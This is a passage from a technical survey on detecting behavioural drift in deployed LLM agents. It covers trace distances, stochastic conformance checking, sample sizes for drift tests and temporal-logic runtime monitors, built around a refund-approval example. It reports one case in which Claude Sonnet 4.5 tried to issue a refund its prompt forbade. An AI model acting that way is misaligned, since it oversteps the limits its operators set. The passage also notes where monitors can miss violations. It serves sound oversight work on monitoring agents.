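| Approval falls from 60% to 20% of runs | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Approval falls from 60% to 56% of runs | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.008 |
| 4% of runs change from L-P-R-N to L-R-N (no policy check) | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
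| Every run looks up the order twice | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |

The second lookup is harmless, but it puts total variation and the Jensen–Shannon distance at their maximum because no deployed trace occurs in the evaluation log. The earth mover's distance is less sensitive to the extra lookup, but it is still more than twice as large for that change as for the loss of 400 approvals, because every step has the same weight. If an analyst counts an approval as five steps and divides by the heavier trace's total weight, deleting an approval produces a distance of 5/9 between the two traces. The earth mover's distance is then 0.22 for the loss of approvals and 0.14 for the second lookup.

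The second and third rows have the same total variation, but the Jensen–Shannon distance is four times as large when the 4% follow a sequence that never occurred in the evaluation. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) uses this distance to compare production traffic with an evaluation dataset, partly because it is very sensitive to such mismatches. This sensitivity makes it a reasonable first choice for finding new behaviour.

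### Stochastic conformance checking

Process mining researchers have built these distances into conformance checking by giving each sequence in the reference process a probability. *Earth Movers' Stochastic Conformance Checking* (Leemans, Syring and van der Aalst, 2019) shows why the probabilities are needed, using a log in which 1% of traces go a-b and 99% go b-a, while the reference process has the proportions reversed. The two distributions overlap by only 2%, but a method that ignores probabilities gives perfect fitness and precision scores.

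Their measure starts with a reallocation function r(t, t′), which gives the share of traces to move from sequence t in the log to sequence t′ in the process. Each row has to add up to the log's share of t and each column to the process's probability of t′. Comparing the deployed refund log with a reference process set to the evaluation's 60% and 40% gives:

| | Process: L-P-A-R-N (0.6) | Process: L-P-R-N (0.4) |
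|---|---|---|
| Log: L-P-A-R-N (0.2) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Log: L-P-R-N (0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Software finds the cheapest valid table by linear programming, a standard optimisation method. The conformance score is then:

EMSC = 1 − min Σ r(t, t′) d(t, t′)

The function d is the distance between two traces. When d is the normalised edit distance, the refund agent scores 0.92. If d is instead 1 for any two different traces, the agent scores 0.6, which is 1 minus the total variation distance.

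Two very different distributions can still get a middling score. One test used a process that allows any activities in any order, with equal probabilities. Only 0.1% of its probability overlapped with the log, but it scored 0.46 with the edit distance because even unrelated traces share a few steps.

Leemans, van der Aalst and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Process Mining*, extended the method to show where the probability moves and to compare two logs directly. In one of their examples, the process performs activity b in 98% of cases and c in the rest. The distance from this process is 0.005 for a log in which every case uses b and 0.245 for one in which every case uses c. Older precision measures do not distinguish the two logs. The distance of 0.245 is modest, even though the usual activity never happens in that log, because only one step in four has changed.

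Comparing two logs directly suits drift measurement well because it doesn't require building a stochastic process model first. In the 2019 experiments, the discovery software that builds these models ran out of memory on 10 of 16 real business logs. For the remaining processes, calculating the edit-distance version sometimes took over an hour, because loops and parallel steps allow a huge number of sequences. The version with unit distances finished within a second. RWTH Aachen describes work that uses the earth mover's distance to detect when and how a business process changes.

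*The Jensen-Shannon Distance for Stochastic Conformance Checking* (Li, Leemans and Polyvyanyy, 2024) proposed a measure that compares the trace distributions of the log and the process with the average of the two. The measure ignores partial similarity between traces, so a trace with one extra lookup counts as entirely new.

*An Entropic Relevance Measure for Stochastic Conformance Checking in Process Mining* (Polyvyanyy, 2020) defines a related measure, the average number of bits needed to encode a trace using the process's probabilities. Computing it takes time proportional to the size of the log. For a trace that the process allows, the number of bits is −log₂ of the trace's probability, so the refund agent's average rises from 0.97 to 1.20 when approvals fall to 20%. If approvals instead rise to 90%, the average falls to 0.80, even though the agent's behaviour has changed. An operator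 should therefore investigate a shift in either direction.

### Stochastic alignments

Probabilities can also help to explain a single trace. An ordinary alignment chooses the nearest allowed sequence, even if that sequence almost never occurs. Li, Polyvyanyy and Leemans (2025), in *Stochastic Alignments*, instead choose the sequence with the lowest loss:

loss(d, p) = (lg(d + 1))^α · (1 − lg p)^(1−α)

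Here d is the number of mismatched steps, p is the sequence's probability and lg is the base-10 logarithm. The analyst sets α between 0 and 1. At 1, the method gives an ordinary alignment, and at 0 it picks the most likely sequence whatever the trace contains.

Suppose 99% of refunds in the reference process need approval, and the agent produces L-R-N. The nearest sequence, L-P-R-N, has one mismatch and a probability of 1%, while L-P-A-R-N has two mismatches and a probability of 99%. With α = 0.5, their losses are 0.95 and 0.69, so the stochastic alignment selects L-P-A-R-N, which shows that both the policy check (P) and the approval (A) are missing. An ordinary alignment would select L-P-R-N and show only the missing policy check.

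Li and colleagues tried the method on a trace from a real travel-permit process. The nearest sequence had three mismatches but a probability of only 0.32%. With α = 0.5, the method selected a sequence with four mismatches and a probability of 7.23%. Both alignments showed two missing approvals by the travel administration. The second also indicated that the employee should have filed the expense declaration after the trip.

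The more likely explanation may be wrong, since the L-R-N run might have been one of the rare small refunds. The method also can't detect the fall in approvals, because when a trace exactly matches an allowed sequence, d is 0 and so is the loss for any α above 0, however rare the sequence is. An operator would use stochastic alignments to diagnose individual deviations and a distance between logs to find changes in frequency.

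### Traces that occur only once

The refund calculations are simple because the logs contain only two sequences. An agent that makes 30 independent choices between two equally likely options can produce over a billion sequences. If this agent produced two logs of 1,000 runs each, they would probably have no trace in common. Total variation and the Jensen–Shannon distance between the logs would then both be 1, even though the agent had not drifted.

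How often traces repeat depends on what the event labels include. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 short tasks, at a temperature of 1.0. The models averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 distinct tool sequences per ten runs. By normalised edit distance, the tool sequences of two runs were 87% similar on average. The arguments were 69% similar, and fewer than 5% of the final responses matched word for word. An analyst would therefore find many repeated traces if the labels contained only tool names, but almost none if they included the final text.

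In that experiment, variation in the tool sequence predicted failure, but variation in arguments did not. This supports leaving out arguments such as the wording of a search, but leaving out all arguments would also remove the refund amount, which determines whether the approval rule applies. Grouping amounts into "up to $100" and "above $100" would keep that information without making every trace unique.

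Longer runs give an agent more opportunities to diverge. *AgentMark* (2026) elicited distributions over actions from agents in repeated runs of the same tasks. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between runs was 0.07 to 0.08 at the first step. Over whole runs, it was 0.18 on ToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, and 0.46 on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. On both benchmarks, later steps varied more than the first. The gap between the benchmarks may be partly due to the different models used on each.

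### Simplifying the traces

One remedy is to count short pieces of traces, such as pairs of adjacent activities. L-P-R-N contains the pairs L-P, P-R and R-N. These recur even when complete traces don't. However, the choice of pieces changes the distance, as total variation for two of the earlier examples shows:

| What the analyst counts | Approval falls from 60% to 20% | Every run looks up the order twice |
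|---|---|---|
| Whole traces | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Adjacent pairs | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Single activities | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Every row compares the same agents, so a distance of 0.2 has no fixed meaning. An operator has to choose the labels and pieces before comparing the logs and use the same ones for both.

Counting pairs can also miss a serious fault. Suppose half the orders are large, and the log has separate labels for looking up a large order and a small one. The evaluated agent seeks approval for every large order and no small ones, while the deployed agent does the reverse. Every trace has changed, but the pair counts are identical, because the policy check always comes between the lookup and the approval or refund. Counting runs of three activities would reveal the fault, but with 20 tools there are 8,000 possible triples compared with 400 pairs, so the counts become sparse again. *Stochastic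 Conformance Checking Based on Expected Subtrace Frequency* (Goulart Rocha, Leemans and van der Aalst, 2024) presents a measure based on how often such runs of activities occur. They argue that existing measures either handle partly matching traces badly or take too much computation.

The earth mover's distance handles unique traces differently, by giving credit for near matches. It still isn't zero for an unchanged agent whose runs vary, and it can miss small changes. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) compared runs of a simulated pole-balancing agent while increasing gravity in small steps. The edit distances changed significantly after some increases but not others.

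Parallel tool calls make traces look more varied than they are, because the same calls can finish in many orders. Leemans, Brockhoff and colleagues provide a stochastic comparison for partial orders, which record only the order that matters. An analyst can also set aside steps that every successful run must contain. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) does this to test whether some models have copied others' habits. For example, every agent has to call the cancellation tool to cancel a flight, but only some check the reservation details first. In the refund example, removing L, P, R and N leaves only whether approval is present, and the earth mover's distance rises from 0.08 to 0.4. The analyst would then need a separate check that the four required steps still happen.

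Embeddings represent activities or text as lists of numbers, so a comparison can account for similarity in meaning. *Conformance checking using activity and trace embeddings* derives a vector for each activity with a technique based on Word2vec, which gives similar vectors to items that appear in similar contexts. It then compares the vectors using a version of the earth mover's distance. This would help if an agent switched between two equivalent search tools, but it could be misleading for the refund agent. A refund and a store credit both come between the policy check and the notification, so their vectors would probably be close. Pair counts are less flexible, but an operator can see exactly which pairs caused a difference. *SAHOO* (2026) applies the earth mover's distance to embeddings of a system's responses. This can detect changes in text but not whether a tool call took place.

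### Distances between real agents

Much of the work on agents so far compares different agents rather than two versions of the same agent. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) used language models to label traces with ten kinds of action, such as planning, retrieval and executing, and compared how often each occurred in 100 traces from each of three agents. Executing made up 29.5% of the labelled actions for SWE-Agent, 20.3% for AG2 and 17.3% for HyperAgent. Ten broad labels were therefore enough to show differences between the agents, but some of these differences may reflect the tasks, because AG2's traces came from mathematics problems and the others' from software repairs.

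*Agent Drift* (2026) proposes a stability index for tracking agents over time that combines twelve measures, including tool frequencies, the edit distance between tool sequences and changes in parameter values. A single index is convenient for alerts, but a fall in one measure can offset a rise in another, so an operator would also need to see each measure separately.

The broadest comparison is by Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, who ran 100 open-weight models in the same harness. They measured differences in the mix of actions, the whole sequence, adjacent pairs and the first action. They also developed a way to compare agents without counting traces at all. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the environment's replies. If two agents, i and j, work in the same environment, the replies cancel out of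 the ratio:

log(P_i(τ)/P_j(τ)) = Σ log(π_i(a_t | h_t)/π_j(a_t | h_t))

Here π_i(a_t | h_t) is the probability that agent i takes action a_t after history h_t. Averaging the ratio over traces from agent i gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how unexpected agent i's behaviour would be if it came from agent j. The calculation still works for traces that occur only once, because it uses the models' probabilities instead of trace frequencies.

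Fujikawa and colleagues avoid running every agent by scoring a shared set of recorded traces with each model and comparing the patterns of scores. The resulting divergence estimates ranked 28 pairs of models in nearly the same order as direct measurements did, with a correlation of 0.95. The estimates were too high by a median factor of 7.5, so they show which agents are most alike but not how far apart they are. The models that the method placed closest together also behaved alike when run. In all four test environments, this similarity was clearer in adjacent pairs of actions than in the overall mix of actions, which is some evidence that such pairs retain useful information.

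The same method can measure a change of scaffold. Fujikawa and colleagues tested 12 models in 12 harnesses on recorded traces from τ-bench, and found that the shift from adding two components together was usually close to the sum of the shifts from adding each one alone. The agreement was weaker in ALFWorld.

An operator can use this approach only if the model's interface returns the log-probabilities of text the operator supplies, which rules out many closed models. The behavioural comparisons also use one run per task, and the researchers did not compare the distances between models with the variation between repeated runs of the same model.

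## How many runs separate drift from chance?

A distance between an evaluation log and a deployment log is evidence of drift only if it is larger than chance alone would produce, and the distance chance would produce depends heavily on the number of runs.

### Why an unchanged agent varies

Some of the randomness is deliberate. The serving software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely token, but in practice the same input often still gives different outputs.

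Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces differences between repeated runs of the same prompt to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, and the results were identical to the last bit. This counts against the common explanation that outputs vary because the chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order.

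A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The server's software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes, so other people's traffic can slightly change the numbers used to compute one customer's answer.

These changes matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

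One different choice can decide whether an agent's run succeeds. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes 30 runs of a data-extraction task by GPT-4o at temperature zero, each with different random data. In every run, the agent first requested page 0 from a source whose pages start at 1. In 14 runs it eventually tried another page number, and all 14 succeeded. In the other 16 it kept repeating the same request and failed. The paper also notes that the interfaces for GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 reject a temperature setting, so developers can't set it to zero.

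Thinking Machines Lab removed the batch effect by rewriting the calculations so that each sum always runs in the same order. All 1,000 answers then matched. The cost was speed: a separate test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. Later work has reduced this cost:

- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built the method into SGLang, a widely used serving program. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead there at about 34%, down from 62%.
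- *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding one request that needed repeatable output to ten that didn't cut a server's speed from 845 to about 415 tokens per second. Its own method checks outputs afterwards and redoes them where necessary, so the cost falls mainly on the requests that need it.
- *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to control the shape of each calculation, and processes 15% to 324% more than batch-invariant serving does.

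Even so, *LLM-42* describes repeatable inference as largely confined to debugging and verification. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time and found that reusing stored calculations for the start of a prompt can still change the output, so batching isn't the only numerical cause. Such reuse matters for agents because they resend their growing history at every step. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that fixing the random seed controls only the sampling and leaves these numerical effects in place.

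*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between repeated temperature-zero runs of the same evaluation.

An agent's surroundings add more variation. Parallel tool calls can finish in different orders, and the scaffold may add the results to the history as they arrive. Search results, stock levels and dates change between runs. In simulated customer service, the customer and the grader are often language models too. Repeatable inference removes none of this variation, because it guarantees the same output only for identical input. It also has a drawback for evaluation, because it produces one trace per task when users may see many.

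### How many runs a comparison needs

A test as small as the scaffold comparison on τ-bench can establish little. The largest gap, 0.267, was four tasks out of 15, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes the noise in a single trial as "of the same order as the spread". At a success rate of 50%, a score from 15 tasks has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.13, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of 0.18. The study compared four scaffolds for each of three models, which makes 18 pairs, and the largest of 18 gaps would be sizeable even if the scaffolds made no difference.

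To plan a comparison, an operator chooses the smallest change worth detecting and two error rates. The false-alarm rate α is the chance of reporting drift when there is none. The miss rate β is the chance of overlooking a change of the chosen size, and 1 − β is the test's power. Bhardwaj gives the standard formula for the number of runs per version:

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × [p_b(1 − p_b) + p_c(1 − p_c)] / δ²

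Here p_b and p_c are the success rates of the baseline and the current version, and δ is the difference between them. The z values from the normal distribution are 1.645 for a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5% and 1.282 for 90% power, and the square of their sum is 8.56. If the success rate falls from 90% to 80%, n = 8.56 × (0.09 + 0.16)/0.01, or about 214.

| Change in the refund agent | Runs per version |
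|---|---|
| Approvals fall from 60% to 20% of runs | 22 |
| Success falls from 90% to 80% | 214 |
| Approvals fall from 60% to 56% of runs | 2,600 |
| Violations rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000 runs | 25,650 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. Doubling a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 is a large relative change, but it adds only one event per 1,000 runs, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

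If the baseline rate of 90% is known exactly, about 100 runs of the deployed agent are enough to detect the fall to 80%. In practice, the baseline is an estimate from a limited evaluation. With 100 evaluation runs, the operator needs about 600 deployed runs for the same power. With 77 or fewer evaluation runs, no number of deployed runs is enough, because the uncertainty in the evaluation alone is too large. The operator can collect deployed runs every day, but can't add evaluation runs later unless it has kept the old configuration working.

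Seeing a rare event once takes fewer runs than measuring its rate. If an event has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the deployed agent skips the policy check in 4% of runs, 74 runs give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. An event with probability 0.001 needs about 3,000 runs for the same chance, so 3,000 runs without a violation do not rule out a rate of about 1 in 1,000.

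Bhardwaj estimates that running each of 50 scenarios 100 times would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents on leading models, at $5 to $15 per run.

### Wald's sequential test

A fixed number of runs is wasteful when the answer is clear early. The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which he set out in a 1947 book, updates a running total after every run and stops when the evidence is strong enough. For the refund agent, the test compares a success rate of 80% (drift) with one of 90% (no drift):

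Λ = Σ log [P(result if the rate is 80%) / P(result if the rate is 90%)]

Each success adds log(0.8/0.9) = −0.118 to the total, and each failure adds log(0.2/0.1) = 0.693. The test reports drift when the total reaches log((1 − β)/α) = 2.89, and accepts the baseline when it falls to log(β/(1 − α)) = −2.25. The results of some simple series are:

| Results so far | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 failures | 2.77 | Continue |
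| 5 failures | 3.47 | Drift |
| 19 successes | −2.24 | Continue |
| 20 successes | −2.36 | Accept the baseline |
| 25 successes, 1 failure | −2.25 | Accept the baseline |
| 31 successes, 2 failures | −2.26 | Accept the baseline |

One failure cancels almost six successes, because failures are twice as likely under drift while successes are only slightly less likely. By Wald's formulas, the test takes about 54 runs on average if the true rate is either 90% or 80%, roughly half as many as a fixed-size test. It takes longest when the true rate is between these, averaging about 80 runs at 85%. To detect a rise in violations from 1 to 2 per 1,000, it averages 6,100 to 6,500 runs, depending on which rate is true, compared with 11,900 for a fixed-size test that also treats the baseline as known.

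Treating the baseline as known can cause false alarms. Suppose the evaluated agent succeeded in 90 of 100 runs but its true success rate is 84%, which is within the margin of error. If the deployed agent is identical, its total will tend to rise, and the test will probably report a change that never happened.

### The inconclusive verdict

Both kinds of test can end without enough evidence, for instance if the budget runs out, so Bhardwaj uses three verdicts. To check whether an agent meets a required success rate, the operator calculates a 95% confidence interval for the agent's rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the requirement and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. If the requirement is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs, the interval is 79% to 96% after 50 runs and 83% to 94% after 100, so both results are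 inconclusive. After 200 runs the lower end is just above 85%, and the agent passes.

For routine release checks, Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per scenario with the sequential test. With the rates used above, the test can accept an unchanged agent within 30 runs only if the agent has no failures in its first 20 runs or just one in its first 26. The probability of that is about 27%, so around 70% of these tests would be inconclusive. An inconclusive verdict sends the release to a person for review instead of blocking it.

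Separately, Bhardwaj's rule for comparing two versions misses a true fall in success of exactly δ about half the time, however many runs there are. A version fails only if the fall is statistically significant and the observed fall is at least the threshold δ. When the true fall is exactly δ, the observed fall is smaller than δ about half the time. Bhardwaj nevertheless claims the full planned power. An operator who wants to detect a fall of 10 points can avoid this problem by setting δ at 5 points. With 214 runs per version, a fall has to exceed 5 points to be significant anyway.

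### What AgentAssay's experiments found

Success or failure is a single bit of information from a run that may contain dozens of steps. *AgentAssay* (March 2026), Bhardwaj's testing framework, also reduces each trace to a behavioural fingerprint, a list of 14 numbers. They describe which tools the agent used, the length and structure of the run, the length of the output, the mix of actions, errors and recoveries, and the cost. Hotelling's T-squared test then compares the average fingerprints of two versions:

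T² = [n_b n_c/(n_b + n_c)] × (f̄_b − f̄_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f̄_b − f̄_c)

Here f̄_b and f̄_c are the average fingerprints, and S measures how much the features vary and move together between runs. A difference of 50 tokens therefore counts much more if the agent's output length is usually stable than if it varies by hundreds. Before the test, the method condenses the 14 numbers into the few combinations that account for most of the variation.

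The experiments comprised 7,605 trials with five models in three scenarios: online shopping, customer support and writing code. The main comparison used four of the models:

| Method | Average new runs | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs, pass or fail | 100 | 0% |
| Sequential test, pass or fail | 22 | 0% |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20 | 86% |
| Full system, using recorded traces | 0 | 94% |

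These results are much weaker than they look. Every run passed, so the success rate never fell and 0% was the correct result for the pass/fail tests. Bhardwaj doesn't explain how the new version differed from the baseline, and says that experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation. If the two versions didn't differ, the 86% is a false-alarm rate. The paper also gives this figure as 79% elsewhere.

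The sequential test's 78% reduction in runs also depends on the perfect success rate, because an unbroken series of successes always reaches the lower boundary after the same number of runs, here 22. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, Wald's formulas suggest a reduction of about half. The zero in the last row is hard to reconcile with the paper's theory, under which comparing versions requires new runs of the new version. The runs were also short, averaging 106 to 561 tokens depending on the model, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for hours. Bhardwaj sells commercial licences for the software, which is another reason to want an independent test.

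A fingerprint can change without the behaviour getting worse. A new version that gives the same answers in fewer words has a different fingerprint but may be an improvement. The fingerprint also contains no amounts, so it can't reveal wrong payments. T-squared compares only averages, so it can miss a change that makes half the runs longer and half shorter. The test is more useful for deciding which traces to read than for deciding whether to withdraw an agent.

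An operator can measure a drift test's false-alarm rate by repeatedly splitting the evaluated agent's runs into two random halves and comparing them. A test with a nominal rate of 5% should flag about 5% of the splits.

### Repeated looks at live data

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test. If an operator tests each day's runs separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Repeatedly testing an accumulating log raises the rate less because successive tests share data. Even so, an ordinary two-sided 5% test has a false-alarm rate of about 19% if the operator tests the log ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result.

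Wald's test allows for a look after every run, but it ends once it accepts the baseline. Restarting it gives chance another opportunity each time. For continuous monitoring, Bhardwaj points to the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method without developing it. CUSUM can use the same points as Wald's test, but the total never falls below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + λ_t)

Here λ_t is 0.693 after a failure and −0.118 after a success. A long series of good runs can't offset later failures and hide a decline. With an alarm threshold of 4, six failures in a row trigger an alarm. By a standard approximation that errs on the low side, an unchanged agent triggers a false alarm about every 1,350 runs, and a fall to 80% takes about 70 runs to detect. A shop that grades 1,000 refunds a day would probably want a higher threshold and accept slower detection.

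### Repeated runs of the same task

The sample-size formulas assume independent runs. Suppose the agent always succeeds on 80% of tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest, for an overall rate of 90%. Running 43 tasks five times each gives 215 runs, but the repeats of an easy task add almost nothing. The usual correction divides the number of runs by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

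Here m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. In this example ρ is 0.44 and the design effect is 2.8, so the 215 runs contain about as much information as 77 runs on different tasks.

This loss matters when the tasks stand for a wider population, such as all future refund requests. It is usually smaller if both versions attempt the same tasks, because comparing them task by task cancels out differences in difficulty. Repeats still help to show which tasks are unreliable, but many are needed. The GPT-4o agent solved one task in 14 of 30 runs, and the 95% interval for its success rate on that task is still 30% to 64%.

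Runs can also depend on one another through the systems they share. Bhardwaj mentions that some providers store and reuse responses, which makes an agent look more consistent than it is, and that models can change during a test. A single tool outage can make 50 runs fail. Alternating between the two versions, instead of running one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, exposes both to much the same conditions.

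### Many measures at once

An operator might track the success rate, the length of runs, the number of approvals and the use of each tool. With 20 independent measures and a 5% test for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which keeps the overall chance at 5%:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed.)
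2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. Only the measures before it count as changed.

Correcting for 20 measures means the smallest p-value has to be 0.0025 or lower to indicate drift. To keep a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80% at that threshold, the operator needs about 418 runs per version, instead of 214 for a single measure. It is therefore worth choosing a few important measures before looking at the data and using the others only to help explain a change. A single T-squared test avoids the correction but doesn't identify which measure changed.

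### Equivalence tests

A test that finds no significant difference may have had too few runs to detect one. Suppose the evaluated agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs and the deployed agent in 41 of 50. The fall of 8 points isn't significant, but the 90% interval runs from a gain of 3 points to a fall of 19. With 50 runs per agent, a test would miss a real fall from 90% to 80% about 59% of the time.

Planning for high power doesn't fully solve this. Bhardwaj's rule passes a new version if the difference isn't significant and the test had enough power. With 220 runs per version, a new version with 187 successes would pass against an old version with 198, even though the data are compatible with a fall of 10 percentage points in the success rate.

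An equivalence test, which Gringras used to compare the safety of scaffolds, reverses the burden of proof. The operator first chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference that would be acceptable, and the null hypothesis becomes that the true difference is at least that large:

H₀: |p_b − p_c| ≥ Δ

The standard procedure runs two one-sided tests, one for a fall of Δ and one for a rise of Δ. At a 5% error rate each, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −Δ and +Δ.

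Suppose the evaluated agent succeeds in 720 of 800 runs and the deployed agent in 712 of 800. The success rate falls by 1 percentage point, and the interval runs from a gain of 1.5 points to a fall of 3.5. The two agents are equivalent with a margin of 5 points, but the result is inconclusive with a margin of 2. A difference can also be statistically significant and still lie within the margin, as Gringras found for ReAct.

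The margin largely determines the cost. If both versions really succeed 90% of the time, a test with 90% power requires:

| Margin | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 195 |
| 5 points | 780 |
| 2 points | 4,870 |
| 1 point | 19,480 |

The operator should base the margin on the consequences of a change, and has to set it before seeing the results. For a shop with 1,000 refund requests a day, a margin of 5 percentage points means accepting up to 50 more mishandled requests a day.

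If only a decline matters, the operator can drop the test for improvement, which reduces the 780 runs to about 617. Rare violations require many more runs. When both versions break a rule once per 1,000 runs, ruling out an increase of one violation per 1,000 takes about 17,100 runs of each. If the evaluation had fewer than about 8,600 runs, no amount of deployment data can give that test 90% power.

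## How does a monitor check a running agent against a rule?

To count violations, an operator has to decide whether each run broke the rule. Reading the traces by hand is slow, and two readers may disagree. Once someone has written the rule in a formal logic, a monitor can automatically check recorded traces or live tool calls against it.

### Rules about order in time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds statements about order in time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if–then". Pnueli's original logic describes endless executions, such as those of an operating system. An agent's session ends, so rules for agents normally use a version for finite traces, LTLf, which De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, compared with the original. A formula is true or false at each event, and a trace satisfies a formula that is true at its first event.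 The main operators, including two that look backwards, are:

| Operator | Name | True at an event if |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | another event follows and φ is true there |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at this event or a later one |
| G φ | always | φ is true at this event and every later one |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at this event or a later one, and φ is true at every event before that |
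| O φ | once | φ is true at this event or an earlier one |
| φ S ψ | since | ψ is true at this event or an earlier one, and φ is true at every event after that, up to this one |

For example, G(Refund → F Notify) means that the agent notifies the customer after every refund.

The same formula can mean different things on endless and finite traces. Suppose an agent that watches a warehouse must satisfy the formula G F Check. If the run never ends, the agent has to keep checking the stock forever. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace, such a formula only constrains the last event, because no later event can contain another check. An agent that checked the stock only once, as the last event of the day, would pass.

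### The refund rule as a formula

The approval rule for the refund agent is:

G ∀o ∀a [(Refund(o, a) ∧ a > 100) → O Approval(o)]

At every event, for every order o and amount a, if the agent refunds a on order o and a exceeds $100, then an approval of order o has already occurred. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and makes the logic first-order, so a rule can compare data from different events. Without it, the rule could only require some approval before a large refund, so one approval would cover every later refund in the session.

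Metric versions of the logic add time limits. With O≤24h in place of O, the rule accepts only approvals from the last 24 hours. If managers can withdraw an approval, the condition becomes (¬Withdrawal(o)) S Approval(o), meaning that the order was approved and nobody has withdrawn the approval since. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) writes such rules in a metric first-order logic and uses an existing monitor, MonPoly, to check them on recorded runs from agent-security benchmarks.

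Some rules depend on facts that no event in the trace contains. In the retail tasks of τ-bench, a refund has to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund even though its prompt forbade it. The paper's system, Agent-C, looks up the payment method in the order record before it allows the call.

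Small differences in how a rule is defined can change which runs pass. AgentLTL, the rule language of Elkoussy and Perez, has a ready-made test called Before, which checks whether the first call to one tool comes before the first call to another and is false if either call never happens. Before(Approval, Refund) therefore fails a run in which the agent correctly refuses a refund. It also passes a run in which the agent gets approval for one order and then refunds two.

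### One obeying run and one violating run

A monitor for the refund rule has to remember only which orders have approval. It handles each event as follows:

1. If the event is an approval, add the order number to the list.
2. If the event is a refund above $100, look for the order number in the list, and report a violation if it is missing.
3. Otherwise, report "undecided" and wait for the next event.

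Suppose a customer wants a $250 refund on order 17. In one run the agent follows the rule, but in another it swaps the digits and gets approval for order 71.

| Event | Obeying run | Verdict | Violating run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lookup, order 17 | Undecided | Lookup, order 17 | Undecided |
| 2 | Policy check, order 17 | Undecided | Policy check, order 17 | Undecided |
| 3 | Approval, order 17 | Undecided | Approval, order 71 | Undecided |
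| 4 | Refund, order 17, $250 | Undecided | Refund, order 17, $250 | Violated |
| 5 | Notify, order 17 | Undecided | Notify, order 17 | Violated |
| End | | Satisfied | | Violated |

Both runs have the sequence L-P-A-R-N, so both align perfectly with the refund process, even if the process has a separate label for large refunds. The monitor finds the error because it compares the order numbers.

### Satisfied, violated and undecided

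Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Monitoring of real-time properties*, defined these three verdicts, and they developed the method further in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011). If u is the series of events so far, the verdict on a rule φ is:

- satisfied, if every possible continuation of u satisfies φ;
- violated, if no possible continuation of u satisfies φ;
- undecided, if some continuations satisfy φ and others don't.

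Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two verdicts is misleading, because it can't distinguish a rule that hasn't been broken yet from one that can no longer be broken. For example, the rule ¬Refund U PolicyCheck forbids refunds until the agent has checked the policy. Before either a refund or a policy check, the verdict is undecided. If the policy check comes first, the rule is satisfied whatever happens later, and the monitor can stop. If the refund comes first, the rule is permanently violated.

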